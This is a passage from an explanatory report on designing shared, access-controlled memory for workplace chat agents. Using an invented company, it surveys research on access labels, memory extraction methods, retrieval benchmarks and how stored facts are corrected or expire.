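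The perfect privacy score overstates how well the system protects secrets. Before the final check, privacy was almost the same as for the ordinary agent, so separating the conversations did little to prevent leaks. This result also suggests that secrets were still reaching the model when it answered unauthorised people. The check removed replies that contained a listed string, and the benchmark counts a leak only if the reply contains one. If Brackwater's list included "£41 million" and the agent wrote "a little over forty million", both the check and the scoring would miss it. The audience rule avoids this problem by keeping the price out of the model's input.

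Fan and colleagues also tested whether the agent could follow formatting instructions from several users at once. With GPT-4.1 nano, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 91.2% when the instructions were compatible, and from 30.9% to 78.1% when they conflicted and the most senior user's had to take priority. Part of the improvement came from letting the model revise its answer after the same automatic checks that later scored it. On compatible instructions, these revisions added only about eight points, so most of the gain came from planning and answering for each user separately. Stronger models improved less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, rose from 93.2% to 98.2% on compatible instructions.

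Separate answers require more model calls and many more tokens. The DeepSeek version still finished the access-control tests 11% faster than the ordinary agent, because the calls run in parallel and each has a shorter input.

### Who writes the labels

The first objection is that software can enforce a label perfectly and still leak information if the label is wrong. In the systems from Accenture and Microsoft, a model decides what enters the memory that others can read, so one bad decision affects every later reader.

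The most defensible version of the design gives each entry the same readers as its source. Members of #heron can read an entry from #heron, and only the people in a direct message can read an entry from it. Copying a membership list takes no judgement. A model may then narrow the readership, for instance when it finds salaries in a folder open to all staff, but only a person may widen it. A mistake by the model can therefore hide an entry from people who would find it useful, but can't show it to anyone who couldn't already read the source. If the model fails to notice the salaries, they remain open to all staff.

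Memories without a label should be treated as private. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) applies this rule to a system in which one agent learns a user's preferences, another tracks the user's current task and a third writes the replies. In 450 trials with every memory marked private, no agent saw another's memories. But these agents all serve the same user, so the result is weak evidence about keeping one colleague's secrets from another.

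A company can also store less, so that it has less to label. The system in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) saves task settings, code and finished outputs in a shared workspace, but never conversations. Owners control the workspace, stewards may edit it, and viewers may use it without changing the original. This would suit a monthly sales report, but it wouldn't preserve the message in which Ruth explained what was wrong with the compiler.

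### Useful facts that the rules withhold

The second objection is that strict rules remove much of the reason for sharing. *GateMem* found a consistent tension among usefulness, access control and forgetting across the memory methods it tested, including policy-aware retrieval.

Lum and Zhang got more encouraging results when they gave three models a vague question, such as what the user should focus on next, and had GPT-5.4 score how well the answers used the user's profile and current task. Memory filtered by the software did about as well as the complete, unfiltered information with GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, and slightly worse with Llama-3.1. It was also faster, taking 7.5 seconds with GPT-4o instead of 19.2. But the agents had marked the profile and task information as shared, so the filter had almost nothing to withhold, and the experiment doesn't show what a company would lose if a third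 of its entries were off limits to the person asking.

The loss probably depends on the type of work. An engineer who needs the compiler version loses nothing, because everyone may read Ruth's warning. A director preparing next year's staffing plan needs facts from several restricted places, and the rule for derived entries is most severe in that case. Brackwater's store will probably be better at answering specific questions than at summarising the company.

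### A read path that skipped the check

Code can also have bugs, and Margalit and colleagues found a serious one in MemClaw, their own company's service. MemClaw divides each customer's agents into groups called fleets. An agent can search for an entry or request it by its ID number. On 30 May 2026 the testers had an agent request, by ID number, an entry from another fleet that its level of trust didn't permit it to read. The service identified the agent correctly, but the code that handled the request checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer, then returned it. At Brackwater, the same bug would let an IT support agent open the finance team's notes because both belong to Brackwater.

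The company fixed the fault the next day, and in a new test the service refused all 36 improper requests and granted all 48 proper ones. In the original tests, search also returned an entry from outside the searcher's scope in 72 of 164 searches, even though the software was supposed to filter by fleet, and 4 of 28 legitimate searches missed the entry they should have found. A separate test found no leaks in 80 searches across fleets, so the filter evidently worked in some conditions and failed in others. The company was testing its own product and didn't compare it with a rival, but it had little reason to exaggerate its own security holes.

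Lum and Zhang ran into a related fault during development. When their software used an agent's ID in place of the user's, it mixed up users whose sessions ran at the same time.

Such bugs weaken the claim that software enforcement is certain, but it still differs from relying on a model. Programmers could trace the MemClaw fault to one function and fix it for every later request. Nobody can do that with a model that mentions Tomasz's surgery in one reply out of fifty. But a fault in the code can expose every entry to anyone who finds it, while a model usually leaks one fact at a time.

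Brackwater should therefore put every route to the store behind a single permission check, including searches, direct links, exports and scheduled summaries. It could also plant harmless entries containing unique code words, as Margalit and colleagues did, and have test accounts try to reach them by each route every night. If a code word turns up in the wrong account, Brackwater can find the fault before an employee does.

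### A trial of sharing under enforcement

Each of these studies leaves out part of what Brackwater needs to know. Rezazadeh and colleagues compared the accuracy of shared and separate memories when everyone could read everything. When users had different access rights, the researchers measured accuracy only with sharing switched on. Johnson and colleagues tested the upkeep of memories more than the answers people got from them, and Fan and colleagues tested conversations of at most ten turns. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which tests a memory shared among users, warns that low leakage in its own probes doesn't justify using such a memory without access control and a privacy review. It also calls for consent before a system shares what it learned from someone.

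A useful trial would collect several hundred real questions and run each one through the same model with three kinds of memory: private entries only, a shared store with the two rules, and a shared store with no rules. Reviewers who already have access to everything would run the unrestricted version offline, so that no employee saw its answers. They would count only questions whose askers were entitled to the answer. If U is the share of those questions that the agent answers correctly, the share of the benefit that survives enforcement is

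(U with rules − U private) / (U without rules − U private)

Suppose the agent answers 60% of the questions with private memory, 80% with the unrestricted store and 75% with the store that has access rules. The rules would still leave three quarters of the benefit of sharing. Brackwater could then repeat the run with declassification switched on, and count how many more questions the agent answers and how many approvals people like Colm have to give.

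The trial should also include improper questions, some asked in channels, and changes of membership partway through. People should judge whether information has leaked, because a search for exact strings would miss a paraphrase. Bhattarai and Vu propose suitable pass marks: no leaks between scopes, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions wrongly blocked, and a loss of less than 10% in task success. Twelve wrong refusals in 400 legitimate questions would be a rate of 3%, but the true rate could still be slightly above 5%. Brackwater would need about 600 questions to be confident of passing.

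When the system wrongly withholds an answer, reviewers should record the cause. If the usual cause is a summary with too many sources, saving smaller entries may be enough. If it is a label that is too narrow, the company can correct it. The trial should also run the same questions with channel notes, which are much simpler to build. If the notes answer nearly as many questions, the shared store isn't worth the extra code, labels and approvals.

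## Which facts in chat are worth saving

Whichever of the four designs Brackwater chooses, it has to decide which messages to save in memory. Its employees may write several thousand messages a day, and most are useless a week later. Some designers have the agent pick out the few facts that seem likely to matter. Others keep the original messages and let the agent search them when someone asks a question.

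One reason to save only selected facts is cost. Another is that a short list lets the agent raise a fact that nobody thought to look for. An engineer who has never heard of the compiler fault won't search for Ruth Adler's warning before starting a release build. The argument for keeping everything is that an extractor has to guess what colleagues will need. If a company keeps its messages, it can improve the search later and run it over the same text.

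Slack normally keeps the messages anyway, so for most companies the question is how much the agent gains from a second, shorter record.

### Five ways to choose

The simplest method is to save a fact only when someone asks. An employee writes "remember that Anil approves compiler changes", and the agent drafts an entry, repeats the wording, says who will be able to use it, and saves it. This produces few useless entries, because a person has already judged the fact worth keeping. But people rarely stop in the middle of a decision to dictate a note, so much of what a team knows is never saved.

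Automatic extraction saves facts without anyone having to ask. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model first reads the two newest messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, then lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software fetches the ten most similar stored entries, and the model chooses one of four operations. It adds the fact if the store has nothing equivalent, updates an entry that the fact complements, deletes an entry that the fact contradicts, or ignores the fact if the store needs no change.

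The model would add an entry for Ruth's warning on 3 February. It would update the entry if she wrote the next day that the fault affects only two meter models, and change nothing if a colleague repeated the warning. The main attraction is lower cost, as Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than an agent that read the whole conversation. But Chhikara and colleagues tested it on conversations between two people, and deletion is riskier in a channel. If Anil Mehta remarks that version 12 has worked fine for him, the model may treat this as contradicting Ruth's warning and delete her entry.

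Some newer systems are more cautious. The update prompt in *DyadMem* (2026) tells the model that changing nothing is a valid result, and the preferred one when the evidence doesn't justify a change. *Uni-Mem* (2026) updates a stored fact only when new information explicitly corrects or replaces it, and stores anything new separately. *MemReader* (2026) argues that a memory system should aim for a store with little noise rather than for extracting more information.

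A third method gives each entry a score. The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues about 25 simulated characters living in a small town:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues gave recency, importance and relevance a weight of 1 each, and scaled each term to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour since the agent last retrieved the entry. Importance is a model's rating of the event from 1 (mundane) to 10 (poignant). Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation.

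The formula would need changes to suit a company. If nobody retrieves Ruth's warning for 60 days, its recency falls to 0.995¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 0.0007, while yesterday's joke about compilers still scores 0.89. The characters also used the formula only to choose what to read, since they saved everything they observed. When a message has just arrived, there is no question to compare it with and all new messages are equally recent, so only importance could help decide whether to save it. Park and colleagues' examples of importance ranged from brushing teeth to a break-up, which would put Tomasz Wilk's surgery far above a compiler version. A company would have to ask the model something else, such as how likely a colleague is to need the fact.

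Linked notes take more work to write but are easier to find. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping cross-referenced index cards. Each note holds the original text and its time, and a model adds keywords, tags and a short description of the context. The software computes an embedding from everything but the time, finds the closest existing notes, and prompts the model to choose which of them to link. The model may then rewrite the description, keywords and tags of those older notes. Ruth's note might start with the tag "compiler" and gain the tag "wrong readings" after a customer complains, so that a support engineer could find it too.

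In a shared store, that rewriting can leak information. A new note from #heron could lead the model to add the tag "acquisition" to an old public note about Lindholm's sensors, so the rule for derived entries must cover tags and links as well as summaries.

The fifth method has the agent draft an entry and a person approve it. One team has tried this in real workplaces.

### CHOIR in four research labs

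Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2025) built CHOIR, a Slack chatbot that answers questions from a research lab's shared documents and helps keep them up to date. When a student asks a question in a channel or direct message, CHOIR searches the documents and replies with links to the passages it used, or says that they don't contain the answer. The student can then share the exchange with colleagues, anonymously if they prefer.

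When someone posts a useful reply, anyone in the conversation can mention CHOIR. It reads the ten most recent messages and drafts an addition to the documents. The person who mentioned it can edit the draft and send it to the lab's director. The director sees the draft with the contributor's name, chooses a file, reviews the proposed change against the existing text, and applies or rejects it. CHOIR then reports the result in the original channel. An earlier design by Lee and colleagues also saved the source messages in the document's revision history, so later readers could see why the text had changed.

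Four university labs used CHOIR for a month in the summer of 2025, with four directors and 18 students taking part. They asked 107 questions, and CHOIR answered 45 from the documents. Students liked the speed and the links to sources, and one compared CHOIR to a senior member of the lab. Everyone told the researchers they wanted to keep it.

People used the approval process much less. Directors made 27 of their 38 changes to the documents by editing the files directly. Of the 11 changes made through CHOIR, six came from a lab run by one of the paper's authors and five from the other three labs. Only three students tried to suggest an addition. Some students worried that a mistake would stay in the documents and mislead everyone after them, and others thought their experience was too specific to be worth recording. A company could reduce the worry about mistakes by showing a date and a name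 on each entry and making corrections easy.

Privacy affected what the directors could learn. In one lab, where members said they got on well, students asked all their questions in public, and the director responded with 19 edits. In the other three, most questions went to CHOIR in direct messages, often because students feared looking stupid or bothering people. Students shared only 11 of their 95 questions with colleagues, six of them anonymously. Two directors wondered whether anybody was using the chatbot, so they had no way of knowing which documents needed work.

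One student suggested a weekly summary of questions with the names removed. That would help at Brackwater, but in a team of five, a question about parental leave may identify the person who asked it. Lee and colleagues also warn that question histories could become a form of surveillance. Their labs supplied only documents that could be public, so the study offers little guidance on approving entries about salaries or acquisitions.

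### Original messages against extracted facts

The 2025 evidence on conversations between two people was mixed. In the A-Mem paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.9 with linked notes and 18.4 with the full conversation on questions that required combining several facts. On questions designed to trick the model into answering when it shouldn't, it scored 50.0 with linked notes and 69.2 with the full conversation.

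Group chat is harder, because a decision may start in one channel and end in another. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EverMemBench, a benchmark that simulates a year of work on five projects, with 170 employees, 51,023 messages and 2,400 questions. The paper compares four memory systems with models that read a project's entire history.

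Whether a memory system beat the full history depended on the model. Gemini-3-Flash answered 72.6% of questions correctly with the full history and 59.3% with MemOS, the best of the memory systems. GPT-4.1-mini answered 37.4% correctly with the full history and 42.6% with MemOS. The weaker model apparently had trouble finding the relevant details in the full history, so a short selection helped. A stronger model could use details that the selection had left out, which fits *GateMem*'s finding that models using Mem0 answered fewer than half as many legitimate office questions as models given the full history.

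Reading everything took about a million tokens per question, compared with one to three thousand for the memory systems. Messages at a company of Brackwater's size would exceed a million tokens within days, so searching the original messages is the more realistic alternative to extraction. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 120,000 synthetic workplace messages, and a plain keyword search beat four of the five memory systems. The benchmark kept only questions that a retrieval baseline had failed to answer, which should have put search at a disadvantage.

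*EGCForest* (Cui, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added a test on 10,222 anonymised messages from a real company's group chats. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repeated both synthetic tests with a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using each study's best search of the original messages.

| Study | Conversations | Answering model | Search of original messages | Mem0 | A-Mem | The study's own system |
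|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GroupMemBench* | GroupMemBench | GPT-5 | 43.2 | 25.7 | 35.1 | None |
| Lu and colleagues | GroupMemBench | Qwen3.7-Max | 45.5 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 68.2 |
| Cui and colleagues | EverMemBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 37.1 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | EverMemBench | Qwen3.7-Max | 32.1 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 77.9 |
| Cui and colleagues | Real company chats | GPT-4.1-mini | 40.7 | 33.3 | 38.6 | 53.3 |

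Searching the original messages beat both Mem0 and A-Mem in four of the five comparisons, including the one on real messages. The exception is large and hard to explain. On EverMemBench, Lu and colleagues got 32.1% from a search by both keyword and meaning, while Cui and colleagues got 47.7% from the same kind of search with a different model. How the search is done seems to matter about as much as the choice between messages and extracted facts.

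The systems in the last column did best, and both keep every original message. Cui and colleagues' system files each message by channel, by the people involved and by the piece of work it concerns, and writes summaries that help the search find the right messages. In Lu and colleagues' system, a model proposes a change to the current state of something, such as a meeting time, and quotes the message that supports it. Ordinary code checks the quotation against the message before accepting the change.

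Both teams tested their own designs, and Lu and colleagues' agent makes more model calls because it can search up to ten times per question. Even on the real chats, the best system got nearly half the questions wrong. Still, these results favour having the company keep the messages and the agent write short entries that point back to them.

### Never saved, saved wrongly or not found

If the agent can't tell an engineer which compiler to use, the extractor may have skipped Ruth's message or saved it wrongly, for instance as "avoid compiler version 11". Or the store may hold a correct entry that the search didn't return.

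These faults look the same to the engineer but need different repairs. An administrator can tell them apart by finding Ruth's message in Slack, looking for an entry based on it, comparing the two, and then checking whether the entry was in the model's input. If the input included a correct entry and the answer was still wrong, the fault is in the model's reasoning.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues ran a large version of this check in *MEMAUDIT* (2026). They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past and preferences. An agent helped each user with everyday tasks in which the facts could come up. Another model then tried to reconstruct the facts, first from everything the agent had stored and then from the five entries its search returned. The table shows how many of the 1,550 facts it recovered.

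| What the agent stored | Recovered from the whole store | Recovered from five entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 982 | 682 | 300 |
| Mem0's extracted facts | 961 | 628 | 333 |
| A-Mem's linked notes | 950 | 769 | 181 |

In normal use, the model could not recover between 19% and 35% of the facts that it could recover from the whole store. Extraction lost little, since Mem0's store yielded almost as many facts as the complete messages. A-Mem's notes were the easiest to find, probably because the added keywords and descriptions gave the search more to match.

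Keeping every message didn't guarantee success either. In 481 cases, the agent had stored the whole conversation and an AI judge decided that the user had revealed enough to reconstruct the fact, but the model still couldn't do it. Human reviewers confirmed the disclosure in only 22 of the 30 cases they checked, so the judge was sometimes too generous. Measuring task completion wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the agent completed 99.9% of its tasks even with no memory.

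Each of these users had their own agent, and many of the hidden facts were traits that the reader had to infer. One-off events were by far the hardest to recover, with scores of 0.24 to 0.35 from five entries, compared with about 0.73 for preferences about how the agent should help. A team's decision and the reason for it are more like a one-off event than a preference, so Brackwater should expect them to be hard to recover too.

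The group benchmarks also suggest that search is a source of errors. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini exactly the right messages, its accuracy on questions that required several steps rose from 2.4% to 98.0%. But even with the right messages, no model correctly answered more than 60% of questions about how long a piece of work had taken, because the messages included premature announcements that it was finished. In *GroupMemBench*, the supporting message was missing from the model's input in 41% to 79% of cases, depending on the system and the conversations. These figures don't separate facts the system never saved from facts it saved but failed to find.

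For most of CHOIR's 62 unanswered questions, the labs had never written the answers down, so better search wouldn't have helped.

### Ten messages at Brackwater

The table applies all this to ten invented messages. The names and dates in the saved wording matter because a later reader needs to know whom to ask and whether the fact is still current.

| Message | Kind | What to save | Who may use it |
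|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth in #engineering, 3 February: "Release builds must use version 11 of the compiler. Version 12 corrupts the calibration tables." | Convention | "Use compiler version 11 for release builds, because version 12 corrupts the calibration tables. Ruth Adler, 3 February." | All staff |
| Ruth in #engineering, 5 February: "Anil signs off compiler changes from now on." | Owner | "Anil Mehta approves compiler changes. Ruth Adler, 5 February." | All staff |
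| An engineer in #engineering, Monday 9 February: "Test rig's down until Thursday." | Temporary status | "Test rig out of use until 12 February", with that date as its expiry | All staff |
| Anil in #engineering: "Version 12's error messages are so much nicer." | Opinion | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anil in #engineering: "New policy: whoever breaks the build buys the doughnuts." | Joke | Nothing | Nobody |
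| An engineer in #engineering: "Calibration server password is still flowmeter1." | Secret | Nothing | Nobody |
| Tomasz in a direct message, 10 February: "I'm on medical leave for eight weeks from 2 March, for back surgery. Can you help me plan the handover?" | Personal matter | "Away 2 March to 27 April. Needs a handover plan." | Tomasz |
| Ruth in the firmware team's private planning channel, 11 February: "Yes, do that." | Decision | "The March firmware release moves to 20 March. Proposed by Anil Mehta, agreed by Ruth Adler, 11 February." | The channel's 12 members |
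| Colm Brady in #heron: "We can go to £41 million and not a penny more." | Secret | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hana Weiss in #heron, 12 February: "Agreed: nobody contacts Lindholm's customers before we sign." | Decision | "Do not contact Lindholm's customers before signing. Hana Weiss, 12 February." | The channel's six members |

To understand Ruth's "Yes, do that", the extractor has to read Anil's earlier proposal to move the release. If the two had settled it over lunch, there would be nothing to extract. The doughnut message is probably the most dangerous for an extractor, because it begins with "New policy" and a model that doesn't recognise the joke could quote it to a new employee as a rule.

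The agent shouldn't keep the password in memory, even though everyone can read the channel it was posted in and copying that channel's access list would allow the agent to share it with all staff. The agent should tell the engineer to change the password and remove the message.

Tomasz's entry leaves out the surgery because the handover plan doesn't need it, and the entry stays private unless he approves a version for his colleagues. Colm's price stays in #heron, where the six members can look it up. Saving it as a memory entry would put it in the model's input more often, with little benefit to people who already know it.

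Anil's opinion doesn't need an entry, because a search can find his original remark if someone asks about it in May. It has the strongest case for being saved, since he approves compiler changes and may well want version 12 back.

### A simple rule for saving

A company could express these judgements as a rough rule, offered here only as an illustration. Save an entry if

n × b > c + p × L

where n is the number of times the entry is likely to help someone who wouldn't have found the original message, b the value of that help each time, c the cost of clutter, p the extra chance of a leak that the entry creates, and L the harm a leak would do.

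The figures here are invented. Suppose Ruth's warning would save ten engineers £20 worth of time each. The total benefit is £200, and the costs are perhaps £10 for clutter and nothing for leaks, so the agent should save the warning. Colm's price might save two people £5 each, a benefit of £10. If storing the price added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak that cost £1 million in the negotiations, the expected loss would be £1,000. The doughnut rule helps nobody, so even a small cost of clutter rules it out.

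A weak channel note takes up space in every request, so channel notes need a stricter standard for what to save than a large searchable store does. An unused entry in the store does less harm, although it can still push a better one out of the results.

The rule shouldn't apply to every fact. Few employees would accept that the agent may keep their diagnosis because it saves their colleagues enough time. Brackwater should exclude passwords and health details before applying the rule, unless the person concerned asks the agent to keep a health detail for their own use. For everything else, n is the hardest number to estimate, because it requires predicting what people will need.

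### Testing whether anyone can predict reuse

No published study has followed a company's messages for months to see which ones people needed again. Brackwater could run such a study by keeping all its messages, having an extractor write entries alongside them, and recording employees' questions for six months. Reviewers with the necessary access would then find the message that answers each question.

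They could then mix 200 messages that proved useful with 800 that nobody needed, and show each one to the extractor with only the conversation up to that date. Several employees who hadn't seen the later questions would do the same. If the employees can't pick out the useful messages, selection is largely guesswork and the company should put its effort into search. If they can and the extractor can't, the extractor needs better instructions or a person to approve its drafts.

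The same model would also answer each recorded question three times, using a search of the original messages, the extracted entries, and both, with access only to what the asker is allowed to see. If adding the entries to the search corrected 10% of the answers and made another 5% wrong, about 470 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For each wrong answer, reviewers would record whether the fact was never saved, saved wrongly or not found.

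A test based on questions would undervalue entries that help people who don't know to ask, so Brackwater would also need to log each time the agent volunteered a saved fact, such as the compiler warning. It would then need to ask the recipient whether the fact was new to them and whether it changed what they did.

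## Corrections, expiry and outdated facts

A note can be accurate when the agent saves it and wrong a month later. Sometimes a person reverses the decision it records, as Ruth Adler did in May when she announced that version 12 of the compiler was safe. A new entry recording her message should then replace the outdated one (supersession). Other notes record temporary exceptions, such as "Test rig out of use until 12 February", which stops being true on that date even if nobody says so.

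The hardest case is when an owner leaves. Suppose Anil Mehta, who approves compiler changes, posts in July that Friday is his last day. He doesn't mention the compiler, so no message contradicts the entry that names him as approver. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. Itrests on 400 everyday examples, each hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and tested in three ways. At Brackwater, the equivalent tests would be to ask whether Anil still approves compiler changes, to request a draft message seeking his approval, and to ask how to get a change approved. The best model tested, from a group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the question. Newer models may do better, but Brackwater could avoid the problem by having software check the staff directory.

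### A freeze announced, extended and lifted

On 1 June, Ruth posts in #engineering: "No firmware releases until 12 June. The May release reset the alarm limits on some customers' meters." On 10 June she extends the freeze to 26 June. The repair goes faster than expected, and she lifts the freeze at a meeting on Friday 19 June. She forgets to post this until Monday 22 June, when she writes, "Releases have been open since Friday."

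Throughout June, engineers ask the agent whether they may release. In September, Colm Brady asks it why the June update reached customers late. The reason is only in Ruth's first message, which her later ones have superseded.

### Overwriting the old note

The simplest remedy is to keep one entry per subject and rewrite it after each change, as Mem0 does with its update and delete operations. On 10 June the agent changes the end date in its note, and on 22 June it replaces the note with "Firmware releases are open". Engineers then get a clear answer because nothing in memory contradicts it, but the agent can't answer Colm because replacing the old note deleted the reason.

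Overwriting also requires the system to notice every change. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this step separately from question answering. They simulated 20 people whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and labelled 14,948 facts that a memory system should save, including 3,122 updates. After each session they checked what the system had extracted and updated. They also asked a total of 3,467 questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers and graded the results, shown here in per cent.

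| System | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

The systems made few wrong updates, at most 1.2%, but most systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to extraction, because a system that never saved the original fact has nothing to update. If Brackwater's agent missed the message of 22 June, it would hold up releases for a few more days. Missing the extension would be worse, because engineers might ship faulty firmware from 13 June.

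Saving more facts doesn't solve the problem by itself. The conversations included false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. MemOS, which extracted the most facts, ignored only 45% of these details, while Memobase ignored 81%. When Chen and colleagues padded each history to about a million tokens with unrelated talk, Mem0's rate of correct updates fell to 1.5%, while MemOS's rose slightly to 65.3%. Several of the paper's authors work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS.

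These figures are already old. In April 2026, *MemReader* reported a model that made 94.6% of the updates correctly on the same test and missed 5.1%.

### Keeping the dates between which a fact held

The second remedy marks an old fact as ended instead of erasing it. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe their company's memory service, which stores four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it as ended. A model compares each new fact with related older ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, the software sets the old fact's end time to the new one's start time. Each fact also keeps a link to the message it came from.

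For the freeze, the records would look roughly like this.

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No releases until 12 June | 1 June | 10 June | 1 June | 10 June |
| No releases until 26 June | 10 June | 19 June | 10 June | 22 June |
| Releases are open | 19 June | | 22 June | |

Suppose an engineer asked on Saturday 20 June whether she could release, and the agent wrongly said no. The table shows that the agent made this mistake because it had no record of the change until Monday. A single date on each note wouldn't be enough because, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out, a timestamp belongs to the memory and doesn't show how long the fact was true.

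Colm can now get his answer, since the first row links to Ruth's message about the alarm limits.

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. On questions about facts that had changed, GPT-4o scored 83.3% with Zep and 78.2% with the full conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower with Zep (74.4%) than with the full conversation (76.9%), perhaps because weaker models have trouble interpreting the dates.

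The drawback is that old facts can be confused with current ones. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. The model may then receive both the fact that there was a freeze and the fact that it ended, and have to work out from the dates which one applies.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much an obsolete fact can reduce a model's accuracy. For each of 74 questions, they gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the obsolete fact.

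This probably overstates the danger for Brackwater. Both models are small, and many of the "current" facts were false in the real world, such as Thomas Kyd being the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' prior knowledge favoured the obsolete answer. No model has prior knowledge of Ruth's freeze. Still, the precaution takes little effort. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend marking superseded facts as inactive while keeping their history, and software can then leave those facts out unless a question concerns the past.

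Some newer systems do something similar. The one in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) keeps every contradicted fact and filters its search by the date the question is about. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes another, A-TMA, which labels memories as current, historical or transitional and picks the kind the question needs.

Other notes may depend on the one that changed. If the agent saved "Customer training moves to 29 June because of the freeze", somebody should reconsider that date when Ruth lifts the freeze early. *PACMI* (2026) tests such dependencies with 100 cases in which a second memory depends on the first and a third depends on the second. A system has to find the affected memories without discarding a related one that is still valid. At Brackwater, the agent could follow its provenance records to the training note and ask the note's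 author whether the date still stands. Deleting the note automatically would be a mistake, because the trainer may already have booked a room.

### When the newest message is wrong

On 24 June, an engineer who missed Ruth's news writes, "We're frozen until Friday, remember." Zep prioritises new information, so it might record the freeze as back in force.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems can tell a real change from a mistake. It simulated 12 users, each with about 52 sessions and 124 questions, and created three kinds of conflict. In a dynamic conflict, a later statement correctly updates an earlier one, as Ruth's did on 22 June. In a static conflict, the later statement is false, like the engineer's. In a conditional conflict, both statements are true in different circumstances, as when a freeze covers firmware but not desktop software. The table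 gives the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model.

| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |

Of the six systems, LangMem handled real changes best but tied for worst at resisting false ones. For dynamic conflicts, it retrieved the right memory among its top three results 78.4% of the time but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. All six systems did worse when more sessions separated the conflicting statements. MemOS had the best average, and one of the authors works for MemTensor, the company that develops it.

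The static conflicts in this test concern facts that can't change, such as a person's birthplace, so a system could do well by never updating them. That wouldn't help with a freeze, which Ruth can change on any day. At Brackwater, it is useful to distinguish messages by who sent them. Tao and colleagues recommend storing each fact's source and the conditions under which it applies. Code could then let only Ruth or her deputy change the freeze, and the agent could ask Ruth about any message that contradicts it.

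### Expiry by age or disuse

The third remedy removes entries after a time, without waiting for a correction. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed an early version from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. Their formula is

R = e^(−t/S)

where R is the share of the memory that remains, t the time since the agent last recalled it, and S its strength. Strength starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to it and resets t to zero.

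Zhong and colleagues designed this for companion chatbots, which might seem more natural if they forgot things, and called it "exploratory and highly simplified". It would work badly for the freeze. If t counts days, an unused note falls to about 0.1% in a week. But engineers keep asking about the freeze, and a week after its tenth recall that note would still be at 53%. The agent would therefore still remember the freeze after Ruth had lifted it, but would forget the alarm limits long before Colm asked about them.

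An expiry date taken from the message works better. The first note should lapse after 12 June because Ruth gave that date. But an agent that missed her extension would drop the freeze two weeks early. For anything risky, the agent should treat the expiry date as a reason to ask the owner. It is safer to answer "The freeze was due to end on Friday, but check with Ruth" than to say "yes".

### GitHub Copilot's checks against the code

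The fourth remedy is to check a note against its source just before using it. GitHub does this for Copilot, its coding assistant, and combines it with expiry. Several Copilot agents share a memory for each repository (the store that holds a project's code). In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) explains that each note in this memory cites the lines of code that support it. One example note says that a version number must match in three files, and cites the relevant line in each.

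Before an agent applies a memory, GitHub prompts it to read the cited lines in the version of the code it is working on. If the lines contradict the memory, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected one. If they support the memory and it is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the whole store, but judged that it would cost too much and would still leave some checks to do when a memory is used.

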